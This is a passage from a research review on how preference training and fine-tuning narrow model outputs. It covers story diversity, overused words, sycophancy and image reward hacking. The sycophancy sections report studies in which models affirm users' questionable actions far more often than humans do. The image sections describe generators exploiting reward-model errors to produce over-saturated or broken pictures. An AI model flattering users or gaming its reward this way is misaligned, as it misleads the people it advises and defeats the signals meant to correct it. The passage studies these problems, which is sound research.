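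The human study covered only ten topics and one model for each kind of writing, and it measured the diversity of the outputs, not their quality. Zhang and colleagues used another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to score quality. Its scores were slightly lower with verbalized sampling: 61.0 against 61.9 for poems, 56.5 against 59.3 for stories and 82.8 against 84.0 for jokes. A version in which the model reasons before it writes did better on poems, with a diversity score of 25.8 and a quality score of 64.7.

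*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison, was less favourable. It found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers to a question, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 93% with the plain request and 87% when the request also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage from 92% to 94%. These questions are very different from story writing, but the result, like the table, suggests that asking for a list matters more than asking for probabilities.

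If a change of prompt brings variety back, training cannot have erased it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. With ordinary prompts, the diversity score was 22.5 for the base model and 5.3 after preference training. Verbalized sampling raised the trained model's score to about 15, two thirds of the base model's level. The trained model could still write the missing outputs but rarely did so when prompted in the ordinary way. The formula predicts this, since raising a positive probability to a power can make it very small but never zero. The remaining third of the variety may be gone, or a different prompt may recover it.

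The added variety might not come from the base model, however. A request for five jokes implies five different ones, so the outputs will vary more whatever the model learned in its first stage of training. To check, Zhang and colleagues asked models to name US states with probabilities, and compared the answers with how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. GPT-4.1 came closest to the web frequencies with verbalized sampling, at a KL divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for a plain list and 0.54 when it named one state at a time. So the stated probabilities carry some information about the training data, at least for a question this simple.

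Asking a model for something improbable doesn't always produce it. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr to write a story that it would assign a probability below 10%. The result was less predictable than an ordinary story in only 11 of 29 pairs. They suspect that the model turned to melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may well be predictable to a base model. Zephyr is also small, at 7 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues found that smaller models gained less from their method.

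### Rival explanations of the narrowing

Training can narrow a model's outputs even if raters don't prefer the familiar. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual training objective favours majority outputs even when the reward model is perfect.

Suppose 70% of people prefer the tidy goldfish poem to the loose one, and the base model already writes the tidy one 70% of the time. At β = 1, training multiplies the base odds of 7 to 3 by the raters' odds of 7 to 3. The result is 49 to 9, so the tidy poem now appears 84% of the time. The drift penalty preserves the base model's tendency towards the tidy poem, and the raters' preference strengthens it. Without the penalty, a generator that only maximises reward always produces the top-scoring output, even if just 51% of people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call this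 extreme case preference collapse.

One proposal is to replace the drift penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the ideal generator would write the tidy poem exactly 70% of the time. In tests on two language models, this change reduced the mismatch between the generator and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. It would not remove typicality bias, because a generator that matches raters' preferences also matches their taste for familiar text.

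The two accounts differ most clearly when outputs are equally good. In that case, Xiao and colleagues' mechanism preserves the base model's proportions, while typicality bias increases the share of outputs that were already common. But two jokes are rarely exactly equally good, and strong optimisation turns small differences in reward into large differences in frequency, so either mechanism could produce the same coffee pun over and over. One way to tell them apart would be to check whether the jokes that remain after training are the base model's most common ones or the ones people like best.

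Supervised fine-tuning is a more serious rival explanation, because it uses no approval signal. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of open models. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how much the outputs differed in meaning.

In the version of Olmo 3 built for step-by-step reasoning, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and preference training removed only another 4%. In the general chat version, fine-tuning removed 38% and preference training 23%. A third group of models skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that a program can check. These models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

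Story writing followed the same pattern. For each prompt, the base model's 16 stories were as varied as about 7 completely different ones, while 16 stories from the finished reasoning and chat models were each as varied as about 2.6. GPT-4.1-mini judged the finished models' stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models that skipped both stages kept nearly all their variety but wrote no better than the base model.

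Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the reasoning and chat versions to their training examples. The reasoning version learned from the outputs of just two other models. The developers then made the chat version by training that narrowed model on examples from a wider range of sources, and it regained 40% of the lost diversity on a typical task. Preference training therefore had more variety to remove from the chat version.

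These results don't rule out human approval as a cause of the narrowing, because the models that supplied the examples had already been fully trained. If training on approval had narrowed their output, Olmo 3 could have picked up the narrowness by imitating them. The preference stage doesn't test human taste alone either, since a GPT model judged some of the pairs used for the chat version.

Some narrowing is also welcome, because it comes from removing mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at Olmo 3's correct answers, less than 10% of the diversity loss remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Researchers can't split the loss this way for stories, because stories have no answer key.

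Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the collapse in diversity on their own. The change they tested was turning off a model's written reasoning, which left diversity almost unchanged, with a small increase for stories. They did not try asking for several answers at once, as verbalized sampling does, so their result does not rule that method out.

The chat template, the fixed layout that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, may also be a cause. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yun and colleagues, which found that such templates reduce diversity. But templates can't be the whole explanation, because when Nik Khah and Bahreini had their models write stories without one, the trained models still wrote more predictably than the base models.

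### The same model as writer and as judge

If post-training gives a model a general preference for familiar text, that preference should also affect how the model judges stories written by people or other models. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in their main study by following two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training (direct preference optimization). OLMo-2 also has a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

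The models at each stage wrote very short stories for ten prompts, for a total of 1,389 stories. To measure how predictable a story was, the researchers ran it through the other family's base model and averaged the negative logarithm of the probability that model gave each token. A lower average means a more predictable story. The table shows the change in this average relative to the base model's stories.

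| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| Preference training | −7.0% | −24.0% |
| Final reinforcement learning | −7.7% | (no such stage) |

Nearly all of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, and preference training added nothing. If the main cause were a taste for typical text in the preference data, preference training should have made the stories even more predictable. During preference training, each family's stories kept moving towards the style of its own finished model, but they did not become easier for an outside model to predict.

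For the judging half, each model compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers asked which story was better and recorded the probability the model gave each answer. They showed every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position, and adjusted for length. All seven models first passed a basic check, which required them to prefer real stories to the same words in random order at least 80% of the time.

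Training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. No trained judge's estimated probability of picking the more predictable story rose by as much as one percentage point over its base model's. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts, but the upper end of the 95% range was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most. Each pair also contained stories from two different training stages, so it is hard to tell whether a judge prefers predictable text or the work of more heavily trained models.

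The result changed when the question was which story was "more creative". Both base models still passed the scrambled-text check, choosing the real story 95% and 88% of the time, but every trained judge failed it. The supervised fine-tuned version of Zephyr picked the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because training had led it to treat "creative" as "unusual". These are small models, and larger ones may do better, but the failures are a reason for caution about any study that uses a language model to score creativity.

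The judging result weighs against the idea that post-training creates a general preference for the familiar, but it doesn't rule out typicality bias in the training data. Preference training changes how likely a model is to write each output, which need not change which of two stories it judges better. A more direct test would check whether the reward implicit in those changes is higher for more typical stories when quality is equal. The main part of the study also had no human judges, so it didn't measure the human preferences that Zhang and colleagues' account starts from.

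## Judging experiments: what raters and audiences choose

Researchers can test whether people have a typicality bias by asking them to choose between texts. The most informative experiments change one feature of a text and keep the rest as similar as possible. If readers prefer one version, that feature is probably the reason, and the strength of their preference gives an estimate of the reward gap that training would act on.

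### A slight lean towards certain words

Chatbots overuse certain words, and "delve" is the best-known example. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in biomedical abstracts and found that "delves" rose from 0.2 uses per million words in 2020 to 14 in 2024. They listed 21 words whose use had risen sharply without an obvious cause and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than scientists did. These words were far less common in Wikipedia, news text and other likely training material than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the overuse probably didn't come from the first stage of training. Training on human approval was one of the remaining possible causes.

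Juzek and Ward (2025) ran a better test of that idea a year later in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They cut 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, the base model and the finished version, called Instruct, continue from each first half. Instruct used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model and "nuanced" 84 times as often. It used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and all but one of them were also more common in its text than in the scientists' original second halves.

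To test whether people like such words, Juzek and Ward made pairs of abstracts that differed mainly in how often those words appeared. They had Llama Instruct write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords and kept those of 90 to 110 words. They threw out any abstract with a notorious word such as "delve" or "groundbreaking", since readers may have learned to dislike those. They scored each remaining abstract by adding up how much more often the finished model used each of its words than the base model did. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring abstracts for each set of keywords and kept the 30 length-matched pairs with the widest gaps in score.

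Technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries there where English is widely used, nine in ten of them in Africa. Each person saw 20 of the pairs side by side and picked the abstract they preferred overall. The researchers dropped 187 recruits (46.8%) who failed attention checks, answered implausibly fast or completed too few items. Of the remaining 4,039 choices, 52.4% were for the abstract with more of the overused words.

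Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% preference means a reward gap of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10. Ideal training would multiply the odds of the wordier style by exp(0.10β). If a base model wrote 20% of its abstracts in that style, this training would raise that share to 27% at β = 4, 35% at β = 8 and 63% at β = 20. This assumes that the two kinds of abstract would otherwise score the same.

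Even on that assumption, the gap looks too small to explain the biggest jumps. For a rare word, an 84-fold rise like that of "nuanced" would require a β of about 46, and the 29-fold rise of "underscore" would require about 35. The β needed is actually higher, because the 0.10 comes from whole abstracts stuffed with such words, and any single word can account for only part of it. The figure of 84 is also uncertain, since the base model used "nuanced" only once or twice in about two million words. Perhaps the raters who trained Llama liked these words more than the recruits did, or perhaps something other than taste also made the words more common.

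The preference may also be an accident of the sample. The researchers' main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although the same people and the same 30 pairs appear repeatedly. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which again gave an estimate of 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. They report this as highly significant, but they tested it against zero when the relevant comparison is 50%. The estimate is only one and a half standard errors above 50%, and a 95% range would run from about 49% to 55%.

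Readers picked the word-heavy abstract 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. If readers simply liked overused words, the pairs with "nuanced" should have shown the strongest preference, because they had the widest gaps in score. The word's use rose so much that a single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points to an abstract's score, while the word-heavy abstracts averaged 7.2 in total. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that the word stuck out. That is plausible, but it means the scores did not match readers' preferences very well.

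The two abstracts in a pair can differ in other ways too. Llama may structure its sentences differently when it uses "underscore", and readers may have responded to that difference. Juzek and Ward checked the pairs by hand and saw no such pattern, though they don't rule it out.

Even if a judging experiment showed that people clearly prefer the overused words, it wouldn't show how the model learned to overuse them, because it measures what people like and not the effects of training. Llama Instruct differs from its base model in supervised fine-tuning as well as in preference training. Juzek and Ward set supervised fine-tuning aside because they know of no evidence that it causes overuse of words. But in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiments, nearly all of the shift towards predictable stories came with supervised fine-tuning, so it is a plausible cause of the overuse too.

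### When readers recognise the word

In the first study, in 2024, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write two abstracts for each of 30 papers, one with at least three of the 21 overused words and one with none. They recruited 201 people in India, each of whom judged five of these pairs among other items, and kept 607 choices for analysis. Overall, readers chose the abstracts without the words slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174).

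In the half of the pairs where the wordy abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the plain version about 58% of the time, a significant difference (p = 0.023). In the other half, they chose the wordy version about 52% of the time, which could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that some participants had already heard that "delve" is a sign of machine writing. They split the pairs this way only after noticing how many abstracts opened with "delve", and each pair got only about 20 ratings, so the result needs repeating.

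Their materials were also biased against the overused words. If a paper doesn't report beating anything, an abstract forced to include "surpassing" will be worse than one written freely. The later study therefore picked from abstracts that Llama had written without any instruction about words. Because of this change and the removal of the notorious words, the 2025 result doesn't apply to "delve" itself.

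Journalists have suggested that "delve" is ordinary in the English of the people who rate chatbot answers, for instance in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward checked texts in several national varieties of English and found that the 21 words were not especially common in any of them. They now favour other explanations, such as the raters' youth or the nature of the task. Raters who have to choose quickly between two texts on an unfamiliar subject may take certain words as a sign of quality.

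### Agreement in the data

People's preference for replies that agree with the user is better documented than any preference for particular words. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in the part of a public Anthropic dataset where people had picked the more helpful of two replies. They had a language model label the replies' features, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the choice.

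All else equal, people tended to pick the reply that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this match was consistently among the strongest predictors of their choice. They also tended to pick the more truthful reply. When the user is wrong, these two preferences favor different replies, and the average across a dataset can't show which reply people will pick in a given case.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the earlier claim. It re-examines the Anthropic data and two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the difference varied between datasets, and the largest differences often came where agreement was the right response.

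Someone who thanks a chatbot for confirming a correct answer has rewarded accuracy, and training on that choice does no harm if the reward model learns to favour accuracy. But the reward model might learn a cruder rule and favour validation even when the user is wrong. The fault would then be reward-model error, even though the training data contained mostly sensible choices. The paper itself concludes that human preference data contains local pressure towards agreement, which depends on the subject, the user's openness and how the choices were collected.

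### How much more do models affirm?

Personal advice often involves no fact to check, so the question is whether a model takes the user's side too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 11 models advice questions in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how readers respond to being told they are in the right.

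In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, models affirmed users' actions in an average of 87% of responses to 3,027 general advice questions, compared with 39% for humans. Rates for individual models ranged from 77% to 94%. The average gap is about 48 percentage points, which means the models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did. The abstract's phrase "49% more often than humans" understates this gap if read as a relative increase, because 49% above the human rate would be only about 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reports the gap in percentage points, placing the models 38 to 55 points above the human baseline.

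Those rates count only answers that explicitly took a side. Depending on the model, between 57% and 86% of answers took no explicit side, and the same was true of more than two thirds of human answers. Across all answers, the models explicitly affirmed the user about 25% of the time and humans about 12%. The ratio is still two to one, but the gap shrinks to 13 points, and two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, affirmed the user slightly less often than humans did.

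The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They selected only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was at fault. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate is zero because of how the posts were selected, so the 51% shows how often the models disagreed with the forum and can't be used to compare models with people in general. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", whereas the top human comment pointed out that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home.

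For the advice questions, the researchers took the human answers from newspaper columnists and top-rated Reddit comments. Most of this human baseline was therefore also selected by approval, yet it is far less flattering than the models' answers. A likely reason is that the people who upvoted blunt replies were not the ones receiving them. Many of the forum's regulars also enjoy a harsh verdict, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it fits the suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that models become more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts also rate the answers.

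### What affirmation does to its readers

In two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts about a dispute. Reddit users had judged the poster wrong in all four, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read either an affirming reply or one that agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, while staying polite.

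| | First vignette study | Second vignette study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Rated quality of the reply (points on a 7-point scale) | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The figures show the effect of the affirming reply compared with the disapproving one. Willingness to repair combines participants' answers on whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change their own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

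People who got the affirming reply trusted the adviser more and were about 13% more willing to ask it similar questions again. They reported this willingness in a survey, which is weaker evidence about engagement than a record of who came back. Still, it suggests that ratings and continued use would both favor affirming replies here, and that a developer could not use one to correct for the other.

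Participants did not seem to notice the flattery. In written comments, about 7% of those who talked to the affirming chatbot called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one. The affirming chatbot rarely raised the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why people felt less need to apologise.

Neither friendly wording nor the supposed source of the reply made a difference to these effects on people's judgment of the dispute. In the second vignette study, participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated its quality about 0.6 points higher than those who were told an AI had written it, but it influenced them no more.

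The vignette ratings are fairly good evidence of rater bias, because Reddit users had judged the poster to be wrong. Reddit is not an authoritative judge, but the researchers found similar results when paid online workers supplied the baseline for their survey of models. The live chat ratings are weaker evidence. The researchers deliberately asked for conflicts in which both sides had a point, then had one chatbot condemn the user regardless, so people who rated that chatbot lower may simply have recognized bad advice.

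The comparison also lacked a middle option. The researchers say they left out a neutral condition because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. But an adviser can say "you had reason to be upset, and you still owe her an apology", and the experiments didn't test whether people prefer flattery to that kind of reply. Preference training usually compares two answers from the same model, which would seldom differ as much as outright support and condemnation. The gap in a real dataset is therefore likely to be smaller than the ratings here suggest, which fits the modest differences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*.

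Each participant also saw only one reply, whereas most preference data comes from side-by-side comparisons. With both replies in view, a reader might notice that one left out the other person entirely, or might prefer the affirming answer even more strongly. Repeating the vignette study with pairs would be cheap and would give a reward gap directly.

Cheng and colleagues write that optimising for immediate satisfaction "has likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. Their experiments make this plausible by showing that the incentive exists, but the researchers did not train a model on the ratings they collected. The 11 models also differ in too many ways for anyone to infer a cause from their rates of affirmation.

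### Rushed, tired and distressed raters

A reader's preferences may depend partly on their state at the time, though these experiments treat them as fairly stable. Juzek and Ward paid about $15 an hour, warned people who went too fast, and still had to drop nearly half of their recruits. If developers' raters are similarly distracted and less strictly filtered, a good share of preference data may come from people who barely read the answers.

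Raters who click at random do less harm than raters who skim. If half of the raters click at random and the other half choose a story with a stock moral 62% of the time, the recorded preference is 56%, and the reward gap falls from about 0.5 to 0.24. Random clicks weaken the bias, but they weaken the preference for good writing just as much. Raters who skim and judge by headings, length or impressive words add a bias that careful readers would not have. Juzek and Ward think this may be why raters favored words like "intricate". Comparing the choices of fast and slow readers on the same pairs would be one way to check.

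In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Some raters work with prompts about abuse, self-harm or violence, and some may also have spent earlier shifts labelling disturbing material for safety systems.

If a fraction f of the choices come from raters in such a state, and the state raises their chance of picking the comforting answer by δ, the recorded preference shifts by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. This gives a reward gap of 0.12, about the same as for overused words. At β = 8, that gap would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by about 2.6.

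As with any rater bias, collecting more choices under the same conditions would not remove this shift. Measuring how often raters agree might not reveal it either, since people under the same strain may agree with one another. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200, and the correlation between teammates' judgments is 0.1, their choices carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

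Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say clearly that they have a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Public evidence of strain among workers comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it isn't known how often the same people also compare chatbot answers. A developer could check whether raters choose validating answers more often as a shift goes on, or after a run of distressing prompts. Outsiders could check whether models are unusually comforting on prompts about loss and loneliness but not on other prompts. That pattern would be hard to interpret, though, because a company might want its model to behave that way.

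### Poems and prose, with and without expert readers

Whole works are harder to learn from than single words or verdicts because many features vary at once, but they are closer to what audiences choose between.

For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath, and mixed the imitations with real poems by the same writers. People with no special knowledge of poetry identified 46.6% of the poems correctly as human or AI, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, other readers gave the imitations higher ratings overall on qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

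The researchers attribute the preference to the imitations' simplicity. They suggest that readers could follow the imitations at once but mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence. This fits the research on processing fluency behind typicality bias. However, the experiment did not vary simplicity alone. The real poems span centuries, and some are in English that few people now read easily, so clear modern verse had several advantages over them. ChatGPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a preference for its verse over Dickinson's doesn't show whether training on approval made that verse simple. A base model asked for a pastiche might have written just as plainly.

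Trained readers can judge quite differently. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in short passages, and prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to do the same. Expert and lay readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

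The experts strongly preferred the human passages, both for quality and for faithfulness to the author's style. The odds ratio for choosing the AI passage on quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. Lay readers' choices were mixed. If a developer had collected those choices as an approval signal, they would barely have reflected the experts' objections.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, and the experts now preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for style. Lay readers moved in the same direction. So the experts were not simply rejecting machine writing, and the earlier gap between experts and lay readers was not a fixed difference in taste. According to the researchers' analysis, fine-tuning worked because it removed stylistic quirks such as frequent clichés.

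This kind of fine-tuning uses no approval signal, so imitation alone was enough to remove habits that experts disliked. This doesn't show that the habits came from imitation, because further training can cover up a habit whatever its origin.

Expert taste is one standard among several, so the experts' judgments don't establish that the public is missing real flaws. Creative-writing programmes teach particular preferences, such as a dislike of stated morals and tidy endings, and those preferences have changed over time. A reader who wants a consoling poem for a funeral is not mistaken in choosing the plain one. If a product is for the general public, its developer can reasonably ask why a few dozen trained writers should overrule the public.

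Those who side with the experts can answer that trained readers notice flaws that lay readers would also mind if someone pointed them out, such as a cliché or a metaphor that stops making sense on a second reading. The agreement among expert writers that Fein and colleagues cite supports this side less than it seems to, because people with the same training would agree even if it had taught them a fashion. A better test would be to give lay readers more time, or a second reading a week later, and see whether their choices move towards the experts'. If so, the quick judgment was a poor measure of the readers' own taste. Otherwise, "rater bias" is the wrong name for the difference, and a developer has to decide which readers the model is for.

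Even a good judge can't see some flaws in a single comparison. A stock ending may be pleasant in one story and tiresome in the tenth, but a rater who sees two stories at a time can't tell that the model ends most of them alike. People who use chatbots every day do notice the repetition, and the readers in India who turned against "delve" may have done so for this reason. If so, approval data from experienced users would come to penalise the habits they have learned to recognise and keep rewarding those nobody has noticed yet.

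## Training experiments with images and music

Judging experiments show what people choose, but researchers have to train a generator on those choices to see how they affect its output. They have often done this with images, where a drift towards brighter colours or stray people is easy to see. But they have rarely then asked people whether they like the drifted pictures, so it is often unclear whether the raters or the reward model caused the drift.

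### Building an image reward model

Researchers usually build an image reward model by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to people's choices between two pictures made from the same prompt, much as they do with text. These models differ most in the network researchers start from.

PickScore (2023) starts from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. Its developers trained CLIP further on Pick-a-Pic, an open collection of users' choices between generated pictures. HPSv3 (2025) starts from a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, a chatbot that also accepts pictures. Its developers replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score.

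*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models, PickScore and HPSv3, on four collections of human choices between pictures. On average, PickScore gave the preferred picture the higher score 69% of the time, and HPSv3 did 75% of the time. On another benchmark, MMRB2, *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports only 57% for PickScore and 59% for HPSv3. A reward model can therefore predict familiar comparisons fairly well but judge unfamiliar pictures poorly, and strong optimisation tends to produce unfamiliar pictures.

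### Training a generator against it

Many current image generators start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. Developers train them against a reward model in two main ways.

The first uses the reward model's gradient, which describes how the score would change if the picture changed slightly. A method called ReFL runs most of the steps as usual, predicts the finished picture near the end and scores it. It then works backwards through the reward model and the generator to find which changes to the generator's parameters would raise the score.

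The second is reinforcement learning. In Flow-GRPO, the generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and the computer compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Only differences within the group affect what the model learns. If all the pictures of a mountain lake are equally bright, training doesn't push the model toward brighter or darker ones. If one of them happens to include a hiker and scores highest, hikers become more common.

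### Vivid colours, sparse scenes and broken objects

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an open image generator, Janus-Pro, against several rewards, first one at a time and then in combination. They used HPS, a CLIP-based predecessor of HPSv3, to estimate human preference. To assess prompt matching, they used an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects are in the picture, and a vision-language model trained to judge whether the picture matches the prompt.

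Each reward mostly improved what it measured. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours but lowered scores for getting the right objects in the right places. After about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 steps, the measurements began to collapse. Training on either prompt-matching reward produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects but lowered scores for appearance.

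Whichever reward was used in training, some pictures contained artifacts such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To see why no reward discouraged these artifacts, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which, according to human labels, only one picture had them. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, because it still recognizes a bent racket as a racket.

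This is the best evidence in the study for reward-model error, because people could see a fault that the scores didn't reflect. It isn't conclusive, because the people labelled faults but did not say which picture they liked more. Someone choosing quickly between two attractive pictures might overlook an extra finger, and a reward model trained on such choices would learn not to penalize it.

The saturated colours are harder to classify. HPS learned from human choices, so it may score vivid pictures highly because people preferred vivid colours. It may also have learned a shortcut, if the better pictures in its training data happened to be more colourful. Hong and colleagues' benchmark results can't settle this because they come from AI judges. A direct test would show people pairs of pictures that differ only in saturation, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with lists and length in text.

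### A penalty for artifacts

Hong and colleagues also built ArtifactReward, which scores pictures only on artifacts. They gave a vision-language model about 200 labelled pictures and had software repeatedly rewrite the model's instructions until the model separated the clean pictures from the faulty ones. The final instructions tell the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains artifacts.

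ArtifactReward was correct on about 80% of the 202 pairs, compared with 68% for the best existing reward model. The 80% figure would be too high if the test included any pictures used for tuning. The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. The table shows how GPT-4o scored the results on the WISE benchmark, where higher is better and the maximum is 1. The two versions of Janus-Pro have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

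| Rewards used in training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

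The penalty raised realism in every comparison. It usually lowered the aesthetic score when HPS was part of the reward, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour. GPT-4o therefore gave its highest aesthetic scores to pictures that the researchers consider over-saturated. That may be a fault in GPT-4o, or many people may also prefer such pictures.

Training with HPS as the only reward made pictures from the smaller generator, Janus-Pro 1B, more realistic. Their realism was low to begin with, so even a crude reward had plenty to improve. The larger generator started higher, and the same training lowered its realism from 0.55 to 0.47. These results fit the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found in text, though two generators are too few to establish a pattern.

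The realism figures also depend on GPT-4o's grades of pictures that another AI model had helped to select. If the two models rate realism in similar ways, GPT-4o's grades will show a larger gain than people's ratings would.

### Why combining rewards helps only in part

Using HPS and the object detector together gave steadier results than using either alone, but the pictures were still over-saturated. Hong and colleagues found that training remained biased towards raising the HPS score. The pictures also still contained broken objects, because neither reward penalised them.

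In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on an equally weighted sum of four reward models, and the scores improved unevenly. The trained model's pictures scored higher than the original model's on HPS for 83% of prompts, but on each of the other three for only 47–52%. Only 12.7% of pictures improved on all four. Training on one of the other reward models, HP, instead of the sum raised this slightly, to 13.7%.

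They attribute this to previous methods pushing every prompt towards the same maximum score, although a good picture of a grey stone may never score as high as a good picture of a sunset. In the loss they write down, however, that maximum is a constant and has no effect on how training changes the generator. The underlying problem is that these methods have no way to determine when training should stop. Once a picture of the stone is as good as it can be, further training can raise its score only by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

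Their solution gives each prompt its own target. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures per prompt, and the software keeps those that no other picture equals or beats on every reward. Training then aims to raise the scores of weaker pictures towards those of that group. GPT-4o also checks the output at intervals and removes any reward model that seems to be causing damage. On 200 test samples, its judgments of whether reward hacking had occurred matched those of human experts 90.5% of the time.

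Ba and colleagues then had ten people compare their pictures with those from other methods, on 300 prompts.

| Compared with | People chose the new method |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 76% |
| Training on HPS alone | 74% |
| Training on HP alone | 61% |
| A weighted sum of four rewards | 80% |

If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the table implies that people would choose pictures from the model trained on HPS alone over the starting model's roughly 53% of the time, and pictures from the model trained on the weighted sum roughly 45% of the time. Yet training on HPS alone raised the HPS score for 88% of prompts. Most of that increase therefore seems to have mattered little to people, which suggests reward-model error.

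The estimate is indirect, and each percentage in the study's comparison may rest on only about 93 judgments, since every one is an exact multiple of 1/93. That would give a margin of error of around nine points. The scores and the human choices also come from different sets of prompts. By the same calculation, a model trained on HP alone would beat the starting model about 67% of the time, so training on a single reward model can still produce output people prefer.

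### Unrequested people and changes of style

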